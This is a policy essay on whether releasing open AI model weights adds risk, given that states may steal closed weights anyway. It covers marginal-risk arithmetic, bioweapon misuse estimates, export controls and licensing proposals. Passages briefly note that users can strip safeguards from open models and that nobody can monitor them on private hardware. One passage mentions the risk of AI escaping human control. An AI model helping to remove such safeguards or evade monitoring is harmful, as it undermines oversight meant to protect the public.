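Parts of the argument are easier to find in print than the whole. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies signed in July, says that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", partly because attackers can breach them. The letter doesn't cite RAND or distinguish states from criminals.

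Other writers see the danger as coming from lesser attackers and don't discuss what states could steal. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), worries more about misuse by criminals and terrorists than about an open model escaping control. Ryan Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), attributes most of the expected deaths from open models to amateurs with biological weapons. Neither cites RAND, but Greenblatt makes a similar argument about research know-how. He thinks a release does harm if it reveals important advances that rivals don't know about, but adds that most AI companies are "very leaky", so this is rarely the deciding factor.

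In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open source would give more people access to AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He also acknowledged that a significant change in capabilities might make a model unsafe to publish. By August 2026, he was arguing that restricting access to foreign open models wouldn't work and that America should try to make the best ones itself (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026).

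In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, two other RAND researchers, Daniels and Dohmen (2026), also favour open American models. They want the United States to support such models to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its own technology, not because of theft.

### How much release adds

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is now broad agreement that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. A simple measure of what release adds for a single actor is one minus the probability that the actor would otherwise get the same ability by stealing the weights, building a similar model or distilling one.

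Suppose a top state has an 80 percent chance of stealing the weights and a criminal group has a 5 percent chance. Open release would then raise the state's chance of having them by 20 percentage points and the group's by 95, nearly five times as much. These numbers are made up, and RAND's scores can't replace them because each score covers a single step against a weakly protected company.

The calculation also gives a model that arrives late the same value as one that arrives at once. If every route except release takes six months, then without release the state has a 20 percent chance of lacking the model for the whole first year and an 80 percent chance of lacking it for half the year. Release therefore gives the state something it would otherwise lack for an expected 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6 of that year. The table adds a case in which another developer publishes an equally capable model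 after six months.

| Assumption | Top state | One criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Other routes work at once or never | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Other routes take six months | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Other routes take six months, and so does a comparable open model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row the difference between the state and the criminals disappears, since both can download the other model after six months. If the state could steal the weights in three months, its figure would fall to 0.30. The third row is plausible. Alexander puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, and says the gap has stayed there for several years. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year by the research group Epoch AI. How much a release helps criminals therefore depends heavily on what other developers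 publish, which is unrelated to how well anyone guards their weights.

OpenAI faced a version of this question in August 2025, when it tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before release. On questions about practical biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Zhang reports that OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological risks.

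The number of actors changes the result too. Suppose there are three top states and 50 criminal groups, with the original chances of 80 and 5 percent. Release gives the model to an expected 0.6 additional states and 47.5 additional groups, which looks like strong support for the argument. But if the groups' chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets the model without any release is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. If one group is enough to cause a disaster, keeping the model closed doesn't help much. If the harm grows with each group that has the model, keeping it closed prevents most of the harm. (The chances aren't really independent, since fixing one flaw can stop several groups at once.)

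This arithmetic doesn't measure harm, and one state could do more damage with a model than all 50 groups together. For lesser attackers, Greenblatt estimates that open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause roughly 100,000 more deaths a year than closed models with good safeguards. Most of this estimate comes from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1 percent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. An added chance of 0.1 percent would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a chance of about 0.3 percent or some deadlier pandemics.

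Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain. He still wouldn't campaign against such releases, because he thinks open models help outside researchers reduce the larger risk that AI systems escape human control. Alexander is less worried about bioterrorists in the near term because most have been very bad at it. The median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He expects governments to react after the first small AI-assisted attack. Both writers give reasons to worry about amateurs, but neither compares these harms with what states might do, so their work doesn't show that amateurs account for most of the danger.

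### What a top state still gains

A state that can steal a frontier model's weights may not have done so, and no such theft has been publicly confirmed. An OC5 operation can take years and up to $1 billion, while downloading openly released weights is free. The state may also have to repeat the theft for every new model. If each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of stealing five models in a row is about 33 percent.

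Open release may still matter to states, because they may not be able to steal every model they want. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, Banerjee points out that developers would probably tighten their security after a theft, so attackers might have only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if they had many. A state that expected only one chance would presumably save it for a very important model. Until then, each open release would give it weights it had chosen not to steal.

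Secrecy also limits who can use a stolen model. An intelligence agency that wants to hide a theft can't hand the weights to every university and arms manufacturer in the country, but all of them can download an open model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from a Chinese military academy, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 was well behind the frontier by then, so states would have had little reason to steal it. The case is therefore weak evidence about frontier models, but it shows that people working for a state with very capable hackers still find published weights useful.

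*Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warned that rival states could gain substantially from open models. They could save money on training and spend it elsewhere, learn from a model's architecture, and partly get around American controls on chips. NTIA also said that nobody knew how much open models added to a rival's military research. The full report advised against restricting open weights, as CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* notes, but found it too hard to say whether they bring more marginal risk than benefit.

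A stolen copy would give a state many of the same savings, so NTIA's list is strongest against the argument when a state hasn't stolen the model. The same is true of one example in the report. OpenAI told NTIA that it and Microsoft had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using ChatGPT for cyber operations. They couldn't have done this if the hackers had been running the model on their own machines. NTIA also noted that the hackers had used a closed model even though open ones were available. Presumably the closed model was better or more convenient.

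The best reason to think an American release adds little for China may be that Chinese companies already build and publish strong models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the leader of a group of cheap Chinese open models with sophisticated coding abilities. Lawfare reports that US officials say Moonshot achieved this partly by distilling American models on a large scale. Whether or not that is right, China would have a capable model without stealing anyone's weights, and an American release would add only the capabilities in which the American model was still ahead.

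Finally, the 80 percent figure could fall. If developers reached SL5, theft would become much harder, and publishing a model would give a top state far more than it does now. Because publication is permanent and security can improve, weak security is a much better reason to publish models that will be obsolete before it improves than models that will stay dangerous for a decade. Better security can't, however, recover a model that a state has already stolen.

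### States below the top

Most governments never get past OC4, the level of an ordinary state operation. In RAND's table, attackers at this level have at least a 60 percent chance of success with 18 methods of attack, which is closer to the 13 for lesser attackers than to the 29 for top states (OC5). Suppose 40 governments each have a 30 percent chance of getting the model on their own. Open release would then give it to an expected 28 more of them, compared with 0.6 more top states. The argument that states could steal the model anyway is therefore weakest for these governments.

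Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 statement that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state can run such a programme without elite hackers. A mid-sized government with money for chips but few hackers might gain more from an open release than a superpower, which has other ways to get the model, or a gang, which has less use for it.

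Downloading a model's weights doesn't provide the computing power to run them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that running and adapting the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that the misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That nearly reverses the original argument. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The point is still reasonable for the very largest models, although a small group can rent computing power, and needs much less of it to get a few answers than to serve thousands of people. The framework also warns that once one actor has stripped out a model's safeguards, it can pass the altered version on to many others.

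### Does keeping a model closed stop lesser attackers?

A closed model's weights are reliably safe from crime syndicates and insiders only if the developer has SL3 security. The December assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, so the 5 percent figure could be too low for a capable gang or a well-placed employee, though it's probably about right or too high for an amateur.

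A stolen model can also spread beyond the thief. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish one, because its diplomatic relations would suffer if the world learned of the theft. Activists who believe in open source might publish one on principle. Criminals might sell copies, so a single successful theft would improve every other group's chances of getting the model. The argument treats states and lesser attackers as separate, but a leak from a state would give lesser attackers a model they couldn't steal themselves.

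Lesser attackers also have legitimate access to closed models, through the same interface as everyone else. The developer's filters and monitoring are what keep them from misusing a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Users can remove such safeguards from an open model, and, as *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out, nobody can monitor what they do on their own hardware. For an amateur who has no chance of stealing the weights, the loss of safeguards and monitoring is probably most of what a release changes.

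RAND's levels aren't a good guide to who these amateurs are, because they rank operations by their ability to steal weights. Someone with a doctorate in virology and no hacking skills is at OC1 for theft but may be among the most dangerous users of a model. Zhang proposes that, before testing a model, evaluators describe attackers by six attributes, including prior knowledge of the field, money and how long they are willing to work. He also warns that estimates of marginal risk need an agreed baseline for what attackers could do anyway, which is often hard to establish. In the example above, people would disagree about the figures of 80 and 5 percent themselves.

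### Other conclusions from easy theft

If states can easily steal closed weights, publishing them is one possible response, but RAND recommended better security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes the same recommendation for models that companies use internally before release. These models would also be worth more to a state than any it could download, because stealing one would put the state ahead of the public.

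Better security might, however, encourage countries to race to build advanced AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, suggests that winning such a race is less valuable when theft is easy, because the loser can take the winner's weights. Securing the weights would make winning more valuable. The post presents this as a plausible effect and doesn't claim that it's likely or that it outweighs the benefits of security. Easy theft could also make countries hurry, if one that fears losing its lead tries to use it quickly.

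In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because the bureau reasoned that nobody who wanted to threaten American security would bother to obtain them. This test, like the one for what an open release adds, compares a model with what is already freely available. If an equally good model is available, controlling the weights achieves nothing. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones.

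The bureau exempted open models on the grounds that their economic and social benefits currently outweighed their risks. It didn't cite theft as a reason, but the rule makes sense only if rival states don't already have the closed weights. The licence requirement applied to companies exporting weights legally, so it would have done little to stop a spy. An opinion piece in The Hill argued that controls on chips and the largest closed models "miss the mark", because China might gain more influence by making the world depend on its open models. The rule didn't last long enough to test these arguments. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the bureau moved to rescind it and told its officers not to enforce it.

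A stricter response is to control which models developers may train. If a top state will probably steal whatever a company builds, a model that would be dangerous in that state's hands is dangerous as soon as it exists, and deciding then whether to publish it is too late. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system, partly to protect models from theft during development. Before a company could train a model above a large threshold of computing power, a regulator would have to approve its plans, including its estimates of what the model could do, and verify its security. The regulator would then monitor the training and set requirements for deployment, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The proposal mainly follows how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs.

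*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a computing threshold might apply to safe models, that companies might use an unapproved model internally, and that the process could slow American innovation. The proposal would also do more to prevent theft from American companies than to stop foreign companies from publishing their own work, because an American regulator could refuse to let OpenAI train a model but would have no such power over Moonshot.
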